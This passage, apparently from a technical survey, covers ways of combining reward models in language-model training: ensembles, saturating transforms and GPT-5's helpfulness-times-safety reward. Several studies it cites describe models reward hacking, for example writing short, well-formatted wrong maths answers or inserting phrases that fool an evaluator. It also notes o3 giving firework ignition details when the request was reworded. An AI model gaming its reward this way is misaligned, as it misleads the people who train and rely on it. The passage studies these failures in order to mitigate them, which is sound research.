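Suppose five members all give an answer a score of 1.0. The answer might deserve that score, or it might deserve 0.5 and every member has overrated it by 0.5. The aggregation rule gets the same five scores in both cases, so it has to return the same reward.

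Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version. Write each member's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, $r_i = q + e_i$, leaving out prompt offsets. Now pick any function $h$ of the prompt and the answer. If the true quality were $q + h$ and every error were $e_i - h$, the scores would be

$$(q + h) + (e_i - h) = q + e_i,$$

exactly as before. Nothing computed from the scores can distinguish the two situations, so detecting a shared error takes either outside information about quality or an assumption about what shared errors look like. (BSPO, from the previous section, uses outside information of a sort, because it checks whether the answer's words were likely under the training data.)

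Combining the scores also does not reduce the shared error. If every member's score rises by $c$, so do the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus a variance penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shared overestimate of 0.5 multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by 148 under any of these rules.

### How correlation weakens the penalty

Real members fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose their errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two members' errors have the same correlation $\rho \ge 0$. Each error then splits into a shared part and a private part,

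$$e_i = \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i\big),$$

where $c$ and all the $u_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part moves every score together, so the lowest score is

$$\min_i r_i = q + \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\min_i u_i.$$

For five members, $\min_i u_i$ averages −1.16, so correlation shrinks the minimum's average penalty from $1.16\sigma$ to $1.16\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sigma$, and the shared error stays in the reward. The last column of the table gives $5/(1+4\rho)$, the number of independent members whose mean would be as accurate as the mean of these five.

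| Correlation ρ | Average penalty from the minimum | Standard deviation of the shared error | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16σ | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.01σ | 0.50σ | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.82σ | 0.71σ | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.58σ | 0.87σ | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.37σ | 0.95σ | 1.1 |

The previous section compared two equally good answers with error standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, at $\beta = 0.1$. With a correlation of 0.75 between members' errors, the factor by which taking the minimum favors the less disputed answer falls from about 33 to 5.7. A shared overestimate of one standard deviation on the more disputed answer would multiply its odds by 76, which outweighs the penalty. A penalty on the variance weakens faster, in proportion to $1-\rho$, so only a quarter of it remains at a correlation of 0.75.

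Adding members doesn't solve the problem. The variance of the mean's error with $k$ members is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right),$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. The result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, that the error from averaging $n$ reward models shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, can't hold for the part of the error that all the models share.

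Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. They also tended to make the same mistake. Overuse of the label "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on those items, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

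### Several heads on one network

Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, so there is a strong incentive to build ensembles from parts that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses separate linear layers, or *heads*, on one shared network. It compares three heads on a network of 1.3 billion parameters with an ensemble of three separate reward models, taking the minimum in both cases. When scored with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, the two ensembles gave similar policies, and both overoptimised less than a single reward model. The version with three heads needed one pass through the preference data, while the separate models each got three.

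Sharing a network is a useful saving, but it may make the heads less independent. Each head computes its score from the same features, $r_i = w_i \cdot F(x,y)$. If the shared network $F$ gives a good answer and a bad one the same features, every head scores them equally, whatever its weights. Separate networks can at least learn different features.

The researchers didn't measure the correlation between the heads' errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much independence the heads lose. They cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the heads' actual errors. They suggest the results differ because Gleave and Irving studied summarisation, while their own study used general instructions. Alternatively, the full ensemble may not have been very hard to match. If its three members started from the same pretrained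 model, as is usual, it was a finetune ensemble, the weaker kind in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### A guarantee for best-of-n

Afrin and Shihab's paper, from August 2026, also works out how much damage the remaining error can do in best-of-n with the ensemble's mean score. They assume that the error in the mean, $z$, averages zero over the sampled answers and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the largest of the $n$ errors then satisfies

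$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_j}\big] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most this much, plus any prompt offset.

A second bound limits the quality lost by choosing the wrong answer. The chosen answer scores at least as high as the truly best one, so the difference in their quality can't exceed the difference in their errors. The difference in errors is on average at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$, and the prompt offset cancels out of it.

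For normal errors with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 32$, the first bound is 2.63 for a single reward model and 1.18 for five independent ones. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members lower it only to 2.04, and an unlimited number would lower it to 1.86. These are upper limits, and the second bound is especially loose. In 120 simulated settings, the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of the second bound.

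Afrin and Shihab then tried six aggregation rules on real reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and an ensemble of five reward models from three model families picked one. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean picked a correct answer 12 times and the minimum 13 times, while the reward model that had done best on separate data picked one 9 times. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. All five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

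In a separate test, four reward models from the three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model's scores, and they prove that random noise in such a reference cannot be distinguished from an error that all the members share. Two references with unrelated errors would fix this, but good references are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between the two reward models they tried was −0.21.

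### The DPO pilot and the limits of the theory

If disagreement reveals only errors that ensemble members don't share, it might be a poor way to choose training examples. Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. They trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the prompts where the ensemble disagreed most, and another on the same number of random prompts. They used the ensemble's mean score to label the better answer in each pair.

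The researchers repeated the comparison with three seeds. Training on disputed prompts raised a held-out judge's score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three seeds are too few to show either that the method helps or that it makes no difference, and the researchers claim neither.

The researchers don't claim that the mean is the best rule, or that members from different families are more independent than members from the same one. Their data can't support that comparison, because both of the two-member ensembles they tested came from a single family. The guarantee doesn't cover full reinforcement learning, because a policy that keeps training against an ensemble can move to answers where the assumption about the errors no longer holds. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared exploits on those answers. A more general guarantee, which also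 covers the minimum, was valid but uninformative on the maths problems, because it needed about 100,000 pairs of answers with known quality and the researchers had 80.

### Using a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same limit during training. They trained a language model on school maths problems, using as the reward the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy first rose above 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

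They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families, including the model in training. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious, since an evaluator that gives "yes" a probability of 1% lowers the average far more than one that gives it 50%. They didn't test the minimum, which is stricter and might have helped if one evaluator had consistently given the wrong reasoning a low score.

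Showing an evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable in the long run with 10% of the answers known and declined only slightly with 1%.

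## Saturating transforms: adding scores so that every one must be good

Rentschler and Roberts averaged log-probabilities over several evaluators of one quality, but log-probabilities can also combine scores for different qualities. A developer converts each score into the probability that the answer is good on that quality, then adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Wang and colleagues derive a rule of this kind in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Like a minimum, the rule penalises answers that are good on some qualities and poor on others, but its ideal policy is still a product of tilts.

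### Deriving the rule

The derivation starts from what the trained policy should produce, which is answers that the reference policy might have written and that are good on every property. Let $G_i = 1$ mean that answer $y$ is good on property $i$. By Bayes' rule, the reference policy's distribution over such answers is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ times the probability that $y$ is good on everything. An exponent controls how strongly that probability counts:

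$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; P(G_1 = \dots = G_n = 1 \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}.$$

Three steps turn this aim into a reward.

1. The tilt $\exp(u/\beta)$ produces the target policy if $u = \log P(G_1 = \dots = G_n = 1 \mid x,y)$.
2. Assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is $\sum_i \log P(G_i = 1 \mid x,y)$.
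3. Call an answer good on property $i$ if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this has probability $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$.

The result is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

At $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy until a judge calls an answer good on every property. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the judge's approval is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges all had to approve.

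The derivation assumes that users see a single sampled answer. If the developer runs best-of-n or another selection procedure at deployment, a different transformation may be better. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that the best transformation generally depends on the base policy, the reward model and the selection procedure.

### When the judgements aren't independent

The independence assumption applies to judgements of one fixed answer, so it can hold even if helpful answers are more harmful on average. It fails when both judgements depend on something the text doesn't settle, such as who is asking.

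Suppose half of the judges imagine that the person asking about the locked door is a tenant, and call the full instructions both helpful and harmless. The other half imagine a burglar and call the instructions neither. The probability of each property is then 50%, and so is the probability of both together, but multiplying gives 25%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rule therefore gives this answer about 1,000 ($2^{10}$) times too little weight. The rule can also overestimate the probability. If the half of the judges who find an answer helpful are the same half who find it harmful, the true probability of both properties together is zero, but the rule still uses 25%.

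In general, the probability that both judgements are favourable lies between $\max(0,\, p_1 + p_2 - 1)$ and $\min(p_1, p_2)$. The upper limit, which is again the minimum, is correct when every judge who approves an answer on the harder property also approves it on the easier one. Separate reward models each estimate a single property, so they can't show where in this range an answer falls. Wang and colleagues state that the general problem can't be solved without an extra assumption.

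A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. These criteria probably often depend on each other. For instance, an answer shouldn't get credit for applying a formula correctly if it chose the wrong formula. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes adding up criteria because this treats a rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method builds a graph of the dependencies for each query and adjusts the scores before combining them.

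### Diminishing returns and lopsided answers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the transform with two comparisons, both at $\beta = 1$. In the first, one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, so training on those scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. The transformed scores differ by only $\log(0.999/0.99) = 0.009$, which multiplies it by 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between these answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

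The second comparison returns to the two answers with equal raw totals, one at 90% on both qualities and the other at 99% and 45%. The transformed rule favours the balanced answer by

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.99 \times 0.45} \approx 1.8.$$

Giving the reward more weight magnifies both results. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor of 10 becomes 10 billion and the factor of 1.01 becomes 1.09, while the balanced answer's advantage grows from 1.8 to about 395.

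The table shows why. The slope is how much the transformed reward rises per point of raw score, and it equals the probability that the answer is *not* good.

| Score minus reference | Probability of being good | Transformed reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The transform behaves like the raw score far below the reference value, but far above it, further gains add almost nothing. The relative weight of two qualities therefore depends on the answer, unlike in a weighted sum. If an answer has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 10% chance of being safe enough, the slopes are 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, so a small gain in safety adds nine times as much to the reward as the same gain in helpfulness.

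### A ceiling on each tilt

The rule is a sum of functions of single reward terms, so it meets the condition for a tilt that separates. Each term contributes the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})}{\beta}\right) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)^{1/\beta},$$

which can never exceed 1. At $\beta = 1$, an answer level with the reference on one quality can at most double its relative odds by improving that quality. At $\beta = 0.1$, it can gain a factor of at most 1,024. There is no matching limit on how much a bad score can cost, so a large deficit on one quality can outweigh anything the others offer.

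Because the tilt separates, the rule has no interaction between the rewards. It can still express "helpful *and* safe" because probabilities multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As with the weighted sum, if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are policies perfectly trained on one transformed reward each, the joint policy is proportional to $\pi_1\pi_2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

This requires the logarithm. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean of several scores and describes it as a differentiable logical "AND". The geometric mean ranks answers exactly as the sum of the logarithms does, so best-of-n would pick the same molecule with either. But the geometric mean doesn't separate when used as a training reward, and neither does the plain product that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

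### The four-answer example

We can use the scores in the four-answer example as the probabilities of being good, so the reward is $\log h + \log s$ and the tilt is $(hs)^{1/\beta}$.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Both good | Reward | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | Ideal policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.00002% | 11.5% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −1.77 | 0.01% | 21.8% |
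| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.87 | 99.99% | 53.8% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.00006% | 12.8% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the partial answer gets over 99.9%, compared with 53% under the plain average and 97% under the minimum. Much of this difference again comes from scale, because the logarithms spread the four rewards over 1.5 units and the averages spread them over only 0.15. The last column roughly removes that advantage by using $\beta = 1$. The partial answer then gets about the same share as under the average at $\beta = 0.1$, but the two unsafe answers together get 33%, more than their 27% under the average.

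The rule ranks the borderline instructions above the refusal, as the minimum did and for the same reason, so it doesn't favour safety as such. Its advantage is with balanced answers of moderate quality. The weaker partial answer from the earlier example, with 0.45 on both scores, couldn't come first under any weighted sum, but here it gets 85% at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Reference values as soft thresholds

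The reference value acts as a threshold, but the reward changes smoothly across it. An answer exactly at the reference has a 50% chance of being good.

If a developer sets the reference far too high, every answer lies on the straight part of the curve, and the rule becomes a plain sum. If it's far too low, every answer scores near zero, and training has almost nothing left to improve. Reference values also replace weights, so Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights. Lowering the reference for one quality makes that quality saturate sooner, which shifts training effort to the others.

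For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference answer. No stock answer works for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For new prompts, they estimated that percentile with two small predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

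For the combined reward, they changed the harmlessness reference to the starting model's median answer. This has the same drawback as the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues: if a prompt mostly draws harmful answers, one that is only slightly less harmful than the median can count as good. Using a stock refusal as the reference avoids this problem but sets a much stricter standard for every prompt that deserves a real answer.

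### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public preference data, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model fine-tuned on the preferred helpful answers. They evaluated the policy with T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with a medium-sized PaLM-2 model that compared answers directly.

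They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty, $\beta$, and compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The transform shrinks high rewards, so comparing them at one fixed $\beta$ would have mixed the effect of the reward's shape with the effect of its scale. For the combined reward, $\beta$ ranged from about 0.014 to 0.11 with the transform and from about 0.07 to 0.19 with the best weighted sum.

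With a single reward, the transformed version beat the raw one at every KL divergence, according to both judges. It also produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones, as one would expect from the slopes in the table.

The researchers then looked for shortcuts. For helpfulness, they counted answers formatted as lists, the habit that Eisenstein and colleagues had found. For harmlessness, they analysed the topics in a heavily trained policy's answers and discovered that it kept telling users to talk to a professional. They counted answers containing any of seven words, such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Policies trained on raw rewards used both shortcuts heavily, and the transform reduced them substantially. (The word count is crude, since seeing a doctor is sometimes good advice.)

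For the combined test, an answer won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The baseline was a weighted sum. The team tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.6 for PPO. They set the transform's references to match, using the median for both qualities in best-of-n and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in PPO.

The transformed sum won more often than the weighted sum under both best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n used up to 191 samples, a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, which leaves little room for overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there to the preference for balanced answers, and the two scores were closer together under the transformed sum, which supports this. With PPO, the gap grew much larger at high KL divergences as the weighted sum began to overoptimise. The weighted-sum policy got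 very high harmlessness scores, although harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness model harder to compensate.

The test suits the method because winning means beating the median on both qualities, and in the best-of-n experiments the transform used those same medians as its references. A developer who wants that outcome has good reason to use the rule, but the result doesn't show that people would prefer its answers overall. As in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, T5-XXL could also share the smaller reward models' errors.

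An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting the reference value alone changed nothing, as expected, since it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, with zero as the reference for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward. A single fixed reference is too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

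### A less favourable test on one reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, independently tested the log-sigmoid transform on a single reward. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of reshaping the reward, including their own, the sigmoid $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm. The table shows results after one pass through the prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is against the starting model, adjusted for length.

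| Training reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented a complete collapse, but the policy ended training roughly where it started. On held-out prompts, the policy's measured reward kept rising while its win rate fell. Fu and colleagues argue that a training reward should be bounded, because very large rewards of either sign make it harder for PPO to learn its value estimates. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one.

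One weakness of the comparison is that all the methods used the same KL penalty of 0.005, which is weaker than any that Wang and colleagues used with their transform. At that strength, moving from a 90% to a 99% chance of being good still adds 19 units of log-odds, so the ceiling restrains the policy very little. Rescaling the raw reward to run from 0 to 1, a linear change equivalent to a stronger penalty, did nearly as well as the sigmoid. Much of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the scale of the reward.

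Two other results support the reasoning behind the transform. Sigmoid-shaped rewards again benefited from centring, doing consistently worse without a reference value. The reward model's predicted chance of beating a reference answer also tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 80%. Above that level, a higher score was a poor guide to quality, which is a good reason to add little reward for it.

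When there are several rewards, the plain sigmoid lets a strong score make up for a terrible one, so it isn't an obvious replacement for the log-sigmoid. An answer with probabilities of 99% and 1% gets a total of 1.0, the same as one with 50% and 50%. Under the log-sigmoid, the second answer is 25 times as likely as the first at $\beta = 1$. The log-sigmoid prevents a strong score from making up for a terrible one because it has no lower limit, but that may also hurt PPO. Fu and colleagues didn't test combinations of rewards, so how to balance the two concerns remains open.

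### The Inada transform

Economists have long used curves with diminishing returns to describe how much people value an extra unit of something. The *Inada conditions* are a standard set of assumptions about such curves. More is always better, each extra unit adds less than the one before, the gain shrinks to nothing at very high levels, and it becomes infinite as the quantity approaches zero. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapt one of these curves to rewards. With a threshold $\tau$, a penalty slope $b$ and a curvature $\gamma$, their transform is

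$$\mathrm{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau,\\[6pt] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau,\end{cases}$$

and for $\gamma = 1$ the upper branch is $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. The two branches meet at zero, so there's no jump, but the slope changes from $b$ to 1 at the threshold. This is a kink unless $b = 1$. The transform only borrows from the Inada conditions, because its slope below the threshold is constant and never becomes infinite.

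After a small grid search, Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose $b = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. With these values, a negative harmlessness score counts double, and a positive one counts as $\log(1 + r)$. The sum still gives a product of tilts, but the harmlessness tilt has no ceiling because the logarithm is unbounded.

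This version doesn't require every score to be good. In the earlier example of two answers with equal raw totals, the balanced one scores 2.2 on both qualities, and the lopsided one scores 4.6 for helpfulness and −0.2 for harmlessness, with each score measured from its reference value. The balanced answer's reward is $2.2 + \log 3.2 \approx 3.4$ and the lopsided one's is $4.6 - 0.4 = 4.2$. At the KL penalty of 0.2 used in the experiments, the ideal policy makes the lopsided answer about 65 times as likely. Doubling the lopsided answer's slight shortfall in harmlessness lowers its reward by only 0.2, while the logarithm removes about half of the balanced answer's credit for being harmless. Transforming helpfulness as well would reverse the ranking.

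Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data, with reward models of the same size. They used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to compare the results with those of plain, unweighted addition. The table includes two variants that each remove one part of the transform. Win rates exclude ties.

| Variant | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
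|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transform ($b=2$, $\gamma=1$) | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| No extra penalty ($b=1$, $\gamma=1$) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| No flattening ($b=2$, $\gamma=0$) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

The win rate of 0.75 on harmlessness excludes ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons. The transformed model won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. On helpfulness, the two models were nearly even.

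The baseline was also weak. Asked what makes up a culture besides food, the model trained on plain addition offered compliments, a smiley face and a string of disclaimers that it wasn't a doctor. The model trained on transformed scores answered the question, discussing community and belonging. But this baseline used equal weights, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned theirs, and different weights might have avoided much of this behaviour.

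The variants' results are hard to explain. Without the steeper penalty, the transform only reduces the reward for high harmlessness, which should make the model less evasive. Instead, the model avoided answering and won just 7% of the decided comparisons on helpfulness. Removing the flattening, which gives diminishing returns, made the model somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful, so most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these settings, and repeated training runs would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

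Maura-Rivero and colleagues present a single threshold, chosen by experiment, as more principled than the prompt-dependent references of Wang and colleagues. The log-sigmoid ablation suggests otherwise, since a fixed $\tau$ does not correct for prompt offsets. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' May 2026 workshop version repeats the 2025 results and still leaves larger models to future work.

### Yes-or-no scores

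Saturating transforms need graded scores. If a score can only be 0 or 1, any function of it satisfies

$$g(r) = g(0) + \big(g(1) - g(0)\big)\,r,$$

which is a weight and a constant. Transforming such scores one at a time and adding them up is the same as choosing new weights for a plain sum.

Graded scores can turn into yes-or-no scores. Some developers score each criterion by a judge model's probability that the answer meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges push these probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the distinctions between answers disappear. It proposes a transform that levels off at a typical low score and a typical high score, both estimated from the current group of answers to the prompt. These two reference scores change with the policy, whereas Wang and colleagues fix theirs at the starting model's level.

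Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* how a plain sum can fail when every score must be good. They trained a model on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

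Their remedy also puts less emphasis on qualities that are already good, but it relies on averages over many answers. It raises the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three maths benchmarks, a Qwen model averaged 55.9% accuracy before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive weights, though adaptive weighting made it follow the format less often. At any one step, the rule is still a weighted sum, so a wrong answer still earns some reward for its format. Removing the format reward only from wrong answers requires an interaction between the rewards, which transforming each score separately can't provide.

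## GPT-5's safe completions: multiplying helpfulness by safety

Multiplying two rewards makes them interact, because a zero on either one makes the product zero. OpenAI used a product of rewards in the safety training of GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product.

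### Judging the prompt or judging the answer

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with o3, an earlier reasoning model. When a prompt asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance, o3 answered in full and recommended components. It refused a blunter request for the same details, so rewording the request was enough to get them.

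GPT-5 declined to give the numbers even for the neutral wording. It suggested consulting fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and a licensed professional, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI's summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, calls such questions *dual-use*. The person asking might be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb, and the wording of the question is consistent with both.

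Under refusal training, a judgement about the prompt determines which answers earn reward, much as the tag did in Llama 2's switch. If that judgement is wrong, the model is rewarded for the wrong kind of answer. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer itself by how far it violates OpenAI's content policy. The prompt still matters, because the policy requires a refusal when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information requested is general.

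OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to suit the new method. The old policy ruled out requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. The new policy rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but detailed instructions are not.

### The product and its slopes

For an answer with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, the reward is

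$$r = h \cdot s.$$

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets $s = 1$, and a severe or definite violation gets $s = 0$. Borderline and minor violations score in between.

The slope of the reward with respect to helpfulness is $s$, so extra helpfulness raises the reward in proportion to safety. Raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward of a perfectly safe answer, which makes the answer 55 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. The same improvement makes an answer with a safety score of 0.1 only 1.5 times as likely, and has no effect on one with a safety score of zero.

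Likewise, extra safety raises the reward in proportion to helpfulness. Raising safety from 0.2 to 1.0 makes an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 about 600 times as likely, but an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.1 only 2.2 times as likely.

The reward has no jump because OpenAI grades safety by severity. If the safety score could only be 0 or 1, the product would be a gate: safe answers would get their helpfulness score and unsafe answers would get zero.

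Because the reward falls smoothly as the safety score drops, an answer that violates the policy can also get a higher reward than one that complies. Suppose one answer breaks the policy slightly, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.6$, and another complies fully but helps less, with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.54 and 0.50, so the violation scores higher. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but multiplying by the safety score only reduces the reward for a violation. Harsher grading would reduce it further. If every violation got a safety score of 0.5 or less, none could beat a compliant answer with a helpfulness score above 0.5.

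### Why a refusal has to count as helpful

Some requests have no safe direct answer. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and helpfulness means only doing what the user asked. Full instructions get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, while a refusal gets $h = 0$ and $s = 1$, so both earn a reward of zero. The reward then doesn't favour the refusal, and the ideal policy keeps the same odds between the two answers as the reference policy. If the safety model mistakenly gave the instructions a score of 0.05, training would favour them over the refusal.

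OpenAI avoids this by also counting *indirect helpfulness*. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by explaining clearly why it won't comply and offering relevant, safe alternatives. The helpfulness model gives a single score that is high if an answer does well on either kind of help, roughly the maximum of the two. If a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.5, its reward is also 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving that refusal rather than the dangerous instructions by 148. For a curt refusal that scores 0.1, the odds are multiplied by only 2.7.

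### The four-answer example

With the usual scores and $\beta = 0.1$, the product gives the following policy for the locked-door question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Tilt | Ideal policy, product | Ideal policy, average | Ideal policy, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 3% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 5.5 | 7% | 15% | 1.8% |
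| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 66.7 | 86% | 53% | 97% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 4% | 20% | 0.7% |

The product's results fall between those of the average and the minimum, and the two unsafe answers together get about 10%. As before, part of the difference comes from scale, since the average would also give the partial answer 86% at $\beta = 0.041$. The refusal would then come second, while the product puts the borderline instructions second. The weaker partial answer, with 0.45 on both scores, also comes first under the product, but with only 42%.

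This refusal offers no alternatives. If it did, and its helpfulness score rose to 0.3, it would get 21% and the partial answer 70%. At a score of 0.5, the refusal would get 67% and the partial answer 30%. So whether the model answers in part or politely declines depends largely on how indirect help is graded. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks looks more like a polite refusal, although OpenAI describes it as high-level guidance.

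### The product and its logarithm

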